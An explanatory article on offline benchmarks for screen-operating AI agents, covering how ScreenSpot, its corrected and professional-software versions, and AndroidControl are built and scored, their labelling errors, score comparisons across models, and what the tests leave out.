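# Offline benchmarks for computer-use agents: what ScreenSpot, AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey measure

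## How an offline test of a screen-operating agent works

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software on a person's behalf. The person gives an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to text a friend, and the model taps, types and scrolls until it judges the task complete. A GUI agent does this through the graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, menus and text fields that a person would use. Many apps don't give outsiders access to their programming interfaces, which let one program control another. A GUI agent doesn't need that access, which *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) counts among its advantages.

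An offline benchmark tests a screen-operating agent on stored screens. The model receives a screen and names the action it would take, and a scoring program compares that answer with one that a person recorded or labelled earlier. A live benchmark instead puts the agent on a running device, or on an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer), and checks whether the task got done. ScreenSpot, AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey are offline benchmarks from 2024 that researchers still use. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that includes AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey, and *GUI-Libra* (2026) uses a corrected version of ScreenSpot.

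### What the model receives and returns

At every step the model receives the instruction, a view of the current screen and, as a rule, a list of the actions so far. It answers with one action. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the simplest case as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is what the agent can observe at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it picks, and $\pi$ is its policy, the rule (usually with some randomness in it) by which it picks. The observation is always less than the full state of the device. A screenshot shows the app in the foreground and none of the processes running behind it. It also shows nothing of the screens that came before, which is why agents usually need some memory of earlier steps as well.

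The view of the screen can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is the operating system's structured list of the elements on a screen, with each element's text and bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it. AndroidControl stores a screenshot and a tree for every step. Li, Bishop and colleagues introduced it in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), but gave their own agent only the tree, converted to text. A phone screen in their data has about 200 elements, so they first removed most of the elements without a text label. The field has since moved towards screenshots. Sager and colleagues recommend them because text descriptions of screens vary too much in structure between apps and websites.

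The model's answer has two parts, an action type and its arguments. In the format of Li and colleagues, a click needs a pair of screen coordinates, typing needs the text and the position of the field, a scroll needs a direction, and opening an app needs the app's name. Going back, going to the home screen and waiting take no arguments. The model uses a last action type to declare the task finished or infeasible. To tap a search bar near the bottom of one example screen, the model has to output a click with x = 539 and y = 2078. Researchers call the step from "the search bar" to those coordinates grounding, and a model can fail at it even after choosing the right element.

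### One task, step by step

Benchmarks such as AndroidControl are built from recordings of people doing tasks on phones. The annotators wrote down a goal, then carried it out through a web page that controlled a real phone and saved each screen and action. The goal and the saved sequence make up an episode. The action recorded at each step serves as the correct answer.

One example goal in the paper is "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". The table below shows an invented episode for that goal and an invented model that makes one mistake.

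| Step | Recorded screen | Low-level instruction | Recorded action | Model's prediction | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home screen | Open the Clock app | Open app: Clock | Open app: Clock | Yes |
| 2 | List of alarms | Add a new alarm | Click the plus button | Click the Timer tab | No |
| 3 | Clock face for choosing the hour | Set the hours to 6 | Click the 6 | Click the 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Clock face with 6 selected | Confirm the time | Click OK | Click OK | Yes |
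| 5 | New alarm with a row of weekdays | Repeat on Saturdays | Click Saturday | Click Saturday | Yes |

On the second screen, the model taps the Timer tab, and the scoring program marks the step wrong. The model's tap does not affect the third screen, which is the clock face recorded after the annotator tapped the plus button. The model then picks the 6 and matches the recording through the last step. Its step score is four out of five, but it fails the episode under the stricter count, which requires every step to match.

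Qu and colleagues name two assumptions behind this procedure. The screens are static, so every question treats the model as if it were still on the recorded path. The model also receives a history reconstructed from the recording, which can differ from what the model would have done and leaves out any reasoning of its own.

Accepting only one fixed answer at each step also penalises other valid answers. If the third screen had a small keyboard icon for typing the time in digits, tapping it would be a sensible way to set the alarm, but it would score zero. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) criticise benchmarks with a single "golden path" for this reason in *MobiBench*. Their example is booking a flight, where one person would type a destination into the search bar and another would tap a shortcut for exploring trips.

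Before each action, AndroidControl's annotators typed a short description of it, as if telling someone else what to do. These descriptions are low-level instructions, and the goal of the whole task is the high-level instruction. Researchers can test a model on the same episode with or without the low-level instructions. Given only the high-level instruction, the model has to work out both what to do next and where on the screen to do it. When the low-level instruction is added, the annotator has already done most of the planning. An AndroidControl score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. When Qu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, it matched the recorded action in 85.05% of steps with low-level instructions and 61.40% with only high-level ones.

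### What counts as the same action

Two taps on the same button rarely land on the same pixel, so the scoring program needs a rule for when a predicted action matches the recorded one. Later phone benchmarks adapted their rules from *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), which released 715,142 recorded episodes and code for "action matching". The two actions must be of the same type. Two taps match if they lie within 14% of the screen distance of each other, or if both fall inside the same element's bounding box after the program has enlarged it to 240% of its size. Two scrolls match if they run along the same axis, so a scroll up matches a scroll down.

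These rules allow a good deal of imprecision but still count some equivalent actions as different. The phone's back button and an app's own back arrow usually do the same thing, but the distance rule treats them as different actions because they are in different places. AndroidControl's version of action matching accepts either one, but it is stricter about taps, which must fall inside the target element's bounding box.

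Rawles and colleagues checked their method by having people judge a small sample of one agent's episodes, an average of 86.5 from each of four test splits. People passed more episodes than the automatic check, which requires every step to match, because they accepted valid alternatives. The share of matching steps tended to be higher on splits where people passed more episodes, though four splits from one agent are weak evidence of a correlation. The paper describes offline evaluation as "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy".

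### The same task on a live phone

On a running phone, the agent's tap on the Timer tab would open a keypad for setting a countdown. If the agent then returned to the alarms and tapped the plus button, it would have wasted a step or two but could still finish. If it instead entered a 6 into the timer, it might never reach the three later steps that it got right offline.

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) describes a loop in which the system carries out the agent's action on the device, waits for the interface to respond, and records the new state for the next decision. Every action changes the screens that follow, so a run may never recover from one wrong tap.

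Live benchmarks mostly check the result of a task rather than the steps the agent took. For *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) wrote 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Pixel 6 phone, each with its own checking code. If the task is to send a text, the code checks for it in the phone's message database. Rawles and colleagues think comparing an agent's steps with a human demonstration can be misleading, because an agent on a real device can take a different route or correct its own mistakes.

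An offline test can therefore score an agent too low or too high. It underestimates an agent that completes a task differently from the recording. Sager and colleagues cite a web agent whose success rate rose from 12% to 36% when people judged it on live websites, and they treat offline success over whole episodes as a lower bound on the true rate. That bound holds only if the matching rule is strict enough, since a tap 14% of the screen away from the target could easily hit a neighbouring button. Step scores are also biased upwards because the test shows the model the next recorded screen after each mistake, whereas on a real phone it would have to recover by itself.

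### Why researchers still test offline

One reason to test offline is speed. In a live run, each step has to wait for the device to respond to the previous one, and every task needs a clean start. For *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 557 tasks in simulated phone apps, restoring the app's initial state before each task. They allowed up to 50 steps per task, or as many as 27,850 steps for a single model. In an offline test, the screens are already recorded, and when the action history also comes from the recording, a program can send many steps to the model at once.

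Live tasks also take a lot of work to write and maintain. Someone has to build the code that recognises success, often with detailed knowledge of the app, and Im and colleagues point out that an app update can break that code without anyone noticing. Recording a demonstration takes no such expertise. In *AndroidDaily*, Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the small size of live benchmarks to the cost of running tasks on real devices. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, and OSWorld, its counterpart for desktop computers, has 369. AndroidControl has 15,283 demonstrations, most of them for training models and about 1,500 for testing.

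Offline tests are also easier to repeat, because a stored screenshot stays the same for everyone, although it goes out of date as the app changes. Commercial apps change their recommendations, adverts and content from day to day, so two agents tested on live apps a week apart may not face the same test. Feng and colleagues show the same task bringing up different search suggestions in different environments. Live benchmarks can achieve much of the same stability. AndroidWorld fixes the app versions and resets the phone's clock to the same afternoon in October 2023 before every task, and AppSim-Bench replaces 17 popular apps with controllable copies.

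Offline tests can cover a wide range of apps more easily than live tests can. AndroidControl's recordings span 833 apps, far more than any live benchmark described here, while AndroidWorld has 20. AndroidWorld can control its test conditions only by using apps that need no login and keep their data on the device, which excludes much of what people do on their phones. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, many commercial apps detect emulators and won't run on them. They run on physical phones, but testers can't read the apps' internal records there, so a person or another AI model has to judge whether the task succeeded. *PersonalAlign* (2026) relies mainly on offline evaluation for these reasons. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks for older adults, includes an offline set because account states, changing content and login restrictions made some apps hard to control.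 It merges recordings of several routes through each task into a graph, so agents are penalized less for departing from a single route.

### Single screens and whole episodes

The alarm task is an example of step-by-step prediction within an episode, the format used by AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey. GUI Odyssey's tasks are longer and move between apps. *GUIOdyssey* (2024) describes the original release, which has 7,735 episodes that people demonstrated on emulated Android devices. In this format, the model has to choose an action type, supply its arguments and track its progress through the task.

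*SeeClick* (2024) introduced ScreenSpot, which has more than 1,200 instructions for screens from phones, desktop computers and websites. Each item consists of one screenshot, one short instruction that points to an element, and the bounding box that an annotator drew around that element. The model returns a click position, which is correct if it falls inside the box. ScreenSpot tests only grounding, because the instruction already specifies what to click, much as a low-level instruction does in AndroidControl. The items are not grouped into episodes, so a wrong click doesn't affect later steps.

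## ScreenSpot: finding the right place to click

ScreenSpot came out in January 2024 together with a model called SeeClick. Four graduate students in computer science, assigned different platforms, saved screenshots during their normal use of phones and computers. On each screenshot they drew boxes around clickable elements that people use often, then wrote an English command for each one. The web part uses shopping, forum, software development and tool sites from WebArena, a set of websites that other researchers had built for testing agents. ScreenSpot uses new screenshots because a model might already have seen older public ones in training.

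*OS-Atlas* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts 502 ScreenSpot instructions for phones, 334 for desktop computers and 436 for websites. These 1,272 instructions cover more than 600 screenshots. Each target is either text or an icon, a category that includes other controls without text. Icons tend to be harder. A model can often find a text target by looking for the instruction's words on the screen, but a bin icon doesn't contain the word "delete".

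### Clicks and boxes

ScreenSpot's score, click accuracy, is the share of clicks that land inside the box:

$$\text{click accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i \in B_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $p_i$ is the point the model chose for item $i$, and $B_i$ is the annotated box. The bracket is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Some models answer with a box instead of a point, and the scoring program treats the centre of that box as the click.

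Click accuracy counts a click one pixel outside the button as a miss, just like a click in the opposite corner of the screen. *SeeClick* plots how far the model's clicks fell from the centres of their targets, and most of the wrong clicks were close to the right element.

Wu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, intersection over union (IoU), which is common in research on detecting objects in photographs. It compares the predicted box $P$ with the annotated box $B$ by area:

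$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Suppose a button is 200 pixels wide and 50 high, and the model predicts a box of 40 by 20 pixels in the middle of it. The centre of the predicted box is on the button, so click accuracy counts the item as correct. The IoU is 0.08, because the predicted box covers 800 of the button's 10,000 square pixels. This low score wouldn't matter to someone using the agent, because the click would work.

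Click accuracy is closer to what an agent needs, but IoU is useful to people training a model. When Wu and colleagues plotted both measures against the amount of training data, IoU followed that amount more closely. But IoU can't score a model that returns only a point, and the later results in this section all use click accuracy.

### The first scores

ScreenSpot's targets cover 2.01% of the screenshot on average (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025, *ScreenSpot-Pro*), so random clicking would score about 2%. Among the general-purpose models of early 2024, Qwen-VL scored 5.2% and GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, scored 16.2%. SeeClick scored 53.4%, and CogAgent, a larger model built for graphical interfaces, scored 47.4%.

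SeeClick is Qwen-VL with further training on about a million examples, most of which link elements on a screen with their positions. The model's ScreenSpot score rose from 5.2% to 53.4%, mainly because it was trained on the kind of task the benchmark tests. It remained much weaker on icons than on text. On desktop screens, it found 72.2% of the text targets and 30.0% of the icons.

The 53.4% is a plain average of six scores, one for text and one for icons on each of the three platforms. Other papers count every item equally, which gives more weight to the larger categories. The two methods can produce scores a couple of points apart for the same answers.

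### ScreenSpot-V2 and the faulty labels

Wu and colleagues reviewed their model's errors and found that some came from bad questions. Some instructions had spelling mistakes or named elements that weren't on the screen. Others fitted several elements, although only one counted as correct. Some target boxes were in the wrong place, and some questions were near-duplicates.

Wu and colleagues replaced the worst items, redrew boxes and reworded instructions, and released the result as ScreenSpot-V2, which has 1,272 items like the original. They changed 144 items (11.32%), of which 63 were on the web (out of 436), 53 on mobile and 28 on desktop. They describe all of these as annotation errors, but some of the changes seem to be milder edits, such as turning a bare description of an element into a natural instruction.

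Wu and colleagues changed 144 faulty items in the original ScreenSpot and left the other 1,128 (88.7%) the same. Several models have exceeded 88.7% on the original, so they must have scored on some of the faulty items. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports 92.06% for a model with 9 billion parameters, or 1,171 correct clicks. Even if that model got every unchanged item right, it must also have matched the old label on at least 43 of the 144 faulty ones. The true number is probably higher. The model scored 94.10% on V2, and if it did equally well on the unchanged items, it matched the old label on about 110 of the 144.

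A model can still answer correctly when a question contains a spelling mistake or nearly duplicates another. When an instruction fits two elements, the model may pick the one the annotator had in mind. Only a missing element or a badly misplaced box should make a good model fail almost every time.

A model could also match a faulty label because it had seen that label in training. This is a practical risk because Wave-UI, a public training set, contained ScreenSpot items, which Wu and colleagues had to remove before using the set. Nothing suggests that this explains Seg2Click's score, but a score alone can't rule it out for any model.

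A V1 score above 88.7% is therefore possible without cheating, but it includes some agreement with labels that later researchers rejected. Those 144 items account for 11.3 points, far more than the gaps between the leading models, so V2 is the better test for comparing them. The corrections raised OS-Atlas-7B's score from 82.5% to 84.1% and that of UI-TARS-7B, another model for operating software, from 89.5% to 91.6%. These gains are much smaller than 11.3 points, which fits the idea that models could already answer many of the faulty items.

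### ScreenSpot-Pro

Correcting the labels didn't make the screens harder. Many of ScreenSpot's images are crops that show only part of a screen, and most people could use the apps and sites without training. ScreenSpot-Pro tests the same skill on full screens of professional software. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and the basic functions of Windows, macOS and Linux. The applications include Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel.

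Li and colleagues recruited people with at least five years' experience of the software and asked them to do their usual work. When an annotator pressed a shortcut key, a tool captured the screen and displayed the image on top of it. The annotator immediately drew the box and wrote the instruction, so they didn't have to remember later what the click had been for. At least two annotators reviewed every item.

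The ScreenSpot-Pro team preferred screens with more than 1920 × 1080 pixels and switched off display scaling, which would have enlarged the buttons. If someone used two monitors, the screenshot covered both. The average target takes up 0.07% of the image, compared with about 2% in ScreenSpot. On a screen of 3840 × 2160 pixels, that is a square about 76 pixels across. Many models shrink large images before processing them. UGround, one of the models in the first round of tests, accepts at most 1344 × 1344 pixels, which would shrink the square to about 27 pixels across.

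The best model in that first round, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. SeeClick scored 1.1%, and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 0.8%. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the text targets but only 4.0% of the icons. ScreenSpot-Pro counts a target as an icon only if it has no text, so many of the icons are unlabelled toolbar buttons whose meaning only a regular user would know.

Li and colleagues also translated every instruction into Chinese without changing the screens or targets. UGround's score fell by about half, to 7.7%, while OS-Atlas-7B lost about two points, so even a pure grounding test depends partly on how well a model understands the instruction.

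### Scores in 2026

The table below shows how far scores have moved. The figures for the older models come from comparisons in *Seg2Click* and *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The last three rows come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers only ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 20.1% | 0.8% |
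| SeeClick | 53.4% | 55.1% | 1.1% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 82.5% | 84.1% | 18.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 89.5% | 91.6% | 35.7% |
| Seg2Click-9B | 92.1% | 94.1% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 92.7% |

OpenAI's best score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 0.8% to 92.7% in under two years, with GPT-6 Astra now missing about 115 of the 1,581 targets. OpenAI ran the test without tools and reports each model's best result at any effort setting. The Claude figure also comes from OpenAI and is for Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.

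Seg2Click, a much smaller model, marks every pixel where it predicts a click would work, then clicks the middle of the largest marked patch. Most other models write out coordinates instead. Wang and Huang compared the two methods on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, using the same training data and settings. Marking pixels got 24 more items right on ScreenSpot-Pro, a gain of 1.5 points.

Increasing the model's size helped more, especially on the harder test. Going from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters added 4.6 points on the original ScreenSpot and 10.9 on ScreenSpot-Pro. The smallest version already scored 87.4% on the original, so the original now does little to distinguish weak models from strong ones.

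Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, even for the same model and benchmark. Wang and Huang list Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, at 25.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while Liu and colleagues list it at 16.1%. Both papers give 1,581 items for ScreenSpot-Pro and 1,272 for each of the older versions, so the number of items can't explain the difference.

Prompt wording and the size of the image the model receives are more likely causes. *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that results depend heavily on how many tokens, or units of input, a model uses for each image. A gap of nearly ten points is larger than many of the improvements that papers on grounding report.

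### A planner that rewrites the instruction

Zhang and colleagues divide grounding into two tasks, working out which element the instruction means and giving that element's coordinates. A larger model, the planner, can do much of the first task by writing a fuller description of the target for the grounding model to work from. For instance, the planner might turn "Delete this" into "the bin icon at the right-hand end of the top toolbar".

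Wu and colleagues report that SeeClick scores 53.4% on ScreenSpot by itself and 62.9% with GPT-4o as its planner. The first figure is the plain average of six category scores, while the second counts every item equally. Averaging the six categories in both cases gives 53.4% and 60.5%, a gain of 7.1 points rather than 9.5.

UGround-7B gained 8.1 points from the same planner, GPT-4o, while OS-Atlas-7B, the strongest of the three, gained only 2.7. OS-Atlas-7B did slightly worse on desktop text with the planner than without it, but that group has few items, so the difference may be due to chance.

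GPT-4o scores only 18.8% on ScreenSpot when it has to give the coordinates itself. Evidently, it can identify the element an instruction refers to much more often than it can locate that element on the screen. A planner, a larger model that first describes the target, can help more on harder tests. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Zhang and colleagues report 43.2% for their Phi-Ground models alone and 55.0% with a planner. Scores with a planner reflect the performance of both models, so it makes sense to compare them only with other scores of that kind.

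### Cropping, zooming and voting

On large screens, a model can gain even more by making a second attempt on a cropped screenshot. In ReGround, the simplest method that Li and colleagues tried, the model makes a first guess, a program crops the image around it, and the model answers the same question using only the crop. This raised OS-Atlas-7B from 18.9% to 40.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro without further training. The target has the same number of pixels as before, but it fills more of the image, and the model doesn't have to shrink the image as much.

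Crop size makes a large difference. OS-Atlas-7B scored 40.2% with crops of 1024 × 1024 pixels but 25.1% with crops of 512 × 512, which can cut out context the model needs. UGround did best at 768 × 768. Li and colleagues compared these sizes on ScreenSpot-Pro itself, so the best score for each model is probably a little too high.

ReGround also fails when the first guess is far off, because the crop then leaves out the target. When the instruction was to delete a file or folder, OS-Atlas-7B first guessed the File tab of a code editor in the background. To avoid this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o direct the search. GPT-4o suggested the file manager's window and then the bar of buttons at the top, and the grounding model looked for the target there. This method, ScreenSeekeR, reached 48.1% with the same grounding model. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned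 to narrow its own view in several steps and scored 52.8%.

The "no tools" label on OpenAI's figures presumably means that the model couldn't crop the screenshot with code. Without such a label, a reader can't tell whether a high ScreenSpot-Pro score comes from better visual perception or from cropping the screenshot to examine part of it again.

A model can also answer the same question many times and let its answers vote. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, sampled 64 answers per item. They treated each answer as a region $R_k$, either the model's own box or a 50-pixel square around its point, and counted how many regions covered each pixel:

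$$v_{x,y} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \mathbf{1}\left[(x,y) \in R_k\right]$$

The final answer is the largest connected area with the highest count. Voting raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on ScreenSpot-V2 from 80.1% to 83.6% without changing the model, but every click takes 64 attempts.

### Training on the test's own questions

Du and colleagues then used the votes for training. They gave the model the screenshots and instructions of ScreenSpot-V2 without the correct boxes, had it answer each item 16 times, and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. After two passes through the benchmark, the model scored 85.1% on the same items, 1.5 points more than with voting alone.

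Liu and colleagues use the model's confidence in place of a vote. The model writes its answer as a string of tokens, mostly digits and formatting, and assigns a probability to each. It is nearly always certain of the formatting, so they average the probabilities of the coordinate digits only. Out of 16 answers, the one with the highest average becomes a provisional label. Even if that label is wrong, an answer far from it is very likely to be wrong too, since most of the screen is not the target. In the version that did best on ScreenSpot-Pro, the model learns only from the distant answers, as examples of where not to click.

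After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 88.1% to 92.1% on ScreenSpot-V2 and from 24.9% to 33.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. As before, the training used each benchmark's own questions, though not the correct answers. Other models in the same tables were not trained on those screens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat only Du and colleagues' method as a fair comparison.

Most of the improvement carries over to new screens, however, so the gains are not just memorisation. Liu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 5,000 unlabelled examples from GroundCUA, a separate public dataset. It then scored 33.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, slightly more than the 32.7% it reached after training on ScreenSpot-Pro itself. On ScreenSpot-V2, the model scored 1.8 points higher when trained on the test's own questions.

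It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better grounding. The 3-billion-parameter model started from 16.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but Wang and Huang reported a starting score of 25.9% for the same model. With their baseline, the gain is about 7 points instead of about 17. Some of the training may have only made up for a setup that didn't suit the model.

### What the test leaves out

Each ScreenSpot instruction already specifies the click, so the model can't fail by choosing the wrong step or the wrong kind of action. It never has to type, scroll or drag. ScreenSpot-Pro has the same limits, and Li and colleagues left planning and carrying out tasks out of it because the licences of professional software might have caused legal trouble.

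Every item is also supposed to have a target on the screen. In real use, the button may still be loading or be further down the page, and the agent then needs to wait, scroll or report that it can't find the button. ScreenSpot can't reward any of these responses, so a model loses nothing by always clicking somewhere, however unsure it is. The original version included some instructions for elements that weren't on the screen, but only by mistake, and the expected answer was still a click. Wu and colleagues removed the ones they found.

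UI-Vision, a later benchmark of desktop software, tests more than finding single elements. It also has a task on screen layout and another on predicting actions, which involves choosing what to do. Papers on grounding don't necessarily use those tasks, though. Liu and colleagues trained and tested only on the element-finding task, so their UI-Vision scores, like ScreenSpot scores, measure whether a model clicks the right place.

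Even that task is broader than ScreenSpot in that it has separate sets of basic, functional and spatial instructions. The spatial ones are much harder. UI-TARS-7B got 24.3% of the functional items right but only 8.4% of the spatial ones. Showdown, another later test, takes its items from 5,679 clicks that people made while doing tasks on a Mac. They are all left clicks, so Showdown also omits typing, scrolling and dragging.

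## AndroidControl: recorded tasks in 833 Android apps

AndroidControl, which Google DeepMind released in June 2024, has 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 different tasks in 833 apps. Unlike in ScreenSpot, where the instruction already names the element to click, a model may have to work out the next step from the goal of the whole task. The right step may be to scroll, type, wait or stop.

### How people recorded the tasks

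Li and colleagues at DeepMind (a different team from ScreenSpot-Pro's) had 20 paid annotators record the tasks over a year. A language model wrote general descriptions of what apps in 40 categories can do, such as creating a note with details in a note-taking app. The annotators turned each description into one or more specific tasks and chose the apps themselves, so the dataset includes regional and little-known apps as well as Gmail and Spotify. For the last four months, they also took on the roles of 20 invented people with jobs, hobbies and weekend plans, to make the tasks more varied.

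Android in the Wild has almost 50 times as many episodes as AndroidControl, but much of it takes place on websites. The part that uses apps has only about 1,600 different instructions across 167 apps.

AndroidControl tasks take 5.5 steps on average, and about nine in ten take between 1 and 13. People wrote both the goals and the low-level instructions, and Li and colleagues kept the spelling mistakes. Most goals are 8 to 34 words long, and most low-level instructions are 3 to 14. The goals name the app unless it is obvious, so a model rarely has to guess which app to use. Some low-level instructions cover two or more actions, and the dataset repeats these for each action.

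### Four overlapping test splits

Li and colleagues set aside 13,604 episodes for training and 137 for validation, the step of choosing between versions of a model before the final test. They divided the test episodes into four splits to measure how well a model trained on AndroidControl performs on unfamiliar material.

| Test split | What the training episodes lack | Episodes | Steps | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
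| In-domain | Nothing in particular (a random draw from the same pool) | 721 | 3,897 | 296 |
| Unseen app | The apps | 631 | 3,475 | 64 |
| Unseen task | The tasks | 803 | 4,464 | 90 |
| Unseen category | Every app of the same category | 700 | 3,891 | 68 |

The four rows add up to 2,855 episodes, but the test set has 1,543, because an episode can belong to several splits. *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that every unseen-category episode is also an unseen-task episode, as are 607 of the 631 unseen-app episodes. Scores on the three unseen splits therefore come largely from the same recordings, so their agreement is weak evidence that a result holds in three different situations. The paper pools the three splits into 827 out-of-domain episodes, counting each once.

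The names of the splits also fit only models trained on AndroidControl's training episodes. For other models, the in-domain split is new material too. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, T2T-8B, which was trained mostly on examples its developers made from video tutorials. This training raised its low-level score on the whole test set by 7.8 points, from 72.6% to 80.4%, and its scores on the three unseen splits by 5.9 to 6.7 points.

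### The original matching rule

Under the original rule, a prediction is correct if its action type and arguments match the recorded ones. For a click, a long press or a typing action, the predicted point must fall inside the bounding box of the recorded target. Li and colleagues accept any point in the box because a touch anywhere on a button activates it. Typed text, app names and scroll directions must match the recorded ones exactly.

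The rule also treats two pairs of actions as equivalent. The phone's back action matches a click on the on-screen Back button, and opening an app matches a click on an element whose text is the app's name. In the alarm task, a model that tapped the Clock icon instead of using the "open app" action would still get the step right.

AndroidControl stores the coordinates of each click but not the element the annotator meant to hit. The scoring program therefore picks the smallest element in the accessibility tree that contains the point, which can make the target too small. If an annotator tapped the words "Wi-Fi" in a settings menu, the smallest element might be the text itself, and a tap further along the same row would count as a miss even though it would open the same page. Wang and colleagues use the smallest element that a user can interact with, so their targets are at least as large.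 But they are stricter in accepting neither of the two equivalences.

### Steps removed, merged and added

Li and colleagues drop a click from the test if no element in the accessibility tree contains it. This may happen because the annotator touched an empty area or because the tree is incomplete. A dropped click still appears in the action history, because later steps may depend on it. This rule affects few clicks. Even with a shorter list of elements, Wang and colleagues could not match only 122 of the test set's 5,083 clicks and long presses to an element. They count those 122 as errors, so their scores are slightly lower than they would be under the original procedure.

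To type on a phone, a user normally taps the text field and then enters the text. Li and colleagues merge these two actions into one that includes the field's position, and join the two low-level instructions. A model that picks the right words but the wrong field therefore fails the merged step.

They also add a final step to every episode, where the correct answer is "terminate", with an argument that reports the task as successful or infeasible. The annotators' recordings stop when the task is over, so without this step a model would have nothing to predict at that point.

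Together these changes turn 8,444 recorded test steps into 7,897 steps with high-level instructions. Each episode has one added terminate step, so these make up 1,543 of the 7,897, or about one in five. The low-level version has 6,833 steps, partly because annotators sometimes forgot to write a description.

Later papers can refer to the full AndroidControl test set and still score different steps. Wang and colleagues test on the 8,444 recorded steps, with no terminate action, while the T2T paper reports 7,846 steps.

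### Accuracy by type of action

The most detailed results in the original paper are for PaLM 2S, a Google language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on all the training episodes. With only the high-level instruction, it answered 88.1% of the recorded clicks with a click. When it did, it chose the right element 76.2% of the time. The share of click steps that it got right is the product of the two:

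$$0.881 \times 0.762 \approx 0.671$$

So out of 100 recorded clicks, the model got about 67 right, chose another kind of action for about 12, and clicked the wrong element for about 21. The table applies the same calculation to the other common actions. The two columns are the same for going back and waiting because those actions take no arguments. Li and colleagues don't report how often the model gave the right status when it terminated.

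| Recorded action | High-level: right type | High-level: type and argument | Low-level: right type | Low-level: type and argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 88.1% | 67.1% | 93.3% | 79.9% |
| Type text | 76.0% | 57.7% | 84.8% | 72.7% |
| Open app | 93.3% | 79.9% | 98.5% | 86.7% |
| Scroll | 70.9% | 64.2% | 90.4% | 82.3% |
| Go back | 64.9% | 64.9% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Wait | 68.6% | 68.6% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
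| Terminate | 38.6% | – | 67.5% | – |

The model was worst at recognising when a task was finished. With high-level instructions, it did so for only 38.6% of finished tasks. Li and colleagues write that it often confused the end of a task with a pause, but it predicted "wait" for only 12.2% of finished tasks. It predicted a scroll for 30.7% and a click for 16.0%. On a live phone, an extra scroll would usually do no harm, while an extra click might undo the work. The model seldom declared a task finished too early, doing so at 1.3% of the recorded clicks and 5.1% of the recorded scrolls.

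Low-level instructions helped less with stopping than one would expect. The instruction for the added step is just the word "terminate", which appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, but the model still failed to stop in about a third of cases. Li and colleagues suggest only that completion is hard to learn.

Low-level instructions also helped the model recognise when to go back and when to scroll, raising action-type accuracy by 29 and 20 points respectively. People rarely mention these actions when they state a goal, such as finding the cheapest flight, but annotators do when they describe each step.

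### The results in 2024

On the in-domain part of a 500-step sample, the fine-tuned PaLM 2S matched 71.5% of steps with high-level instructions and 86.6% with low-level ones. The best results without training on demonstrations were 42.1% with high-level instructions (GPT-4 Turbo) and 56.7% with low-level ones (a larger version of PaLM). On the full in-domain split, the fine-tuned model scored 70.8% and 83.2%, respectively.

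Its high-level score fell 12.3 points to 58.5% on unseen apps, while its low-level score fell only 4.7 points to 78.5%. Tapping a button on request takes much the same skill in any app, but the steps needed to reach a goal can differ between apps.

Increasing the training set from 1,000 episodes to all 13,604 raised the high-level score by 13.2 points in domain but by only 7.4 points on unseen apps. By extending these trends, Li and colleagues estimated that a model would need a million episodes to get 95% of high-level steps right in domain and 60 million out of domain. The second estimate is very rough, because it is more than 4,000 times the size of their training set. They concluded that collecting more demonstrations may not be enough to make such a model reliable in new apps.

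The difference between Google's own apps and other apps was even larger. In the 500-step sample, the fine-tuned model matched 82.5% of high-level steps in Google's apps and 58.7% in others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the screen descriptions, because their model received only text from the accessibility tree and popular apps tend to label their elements better.

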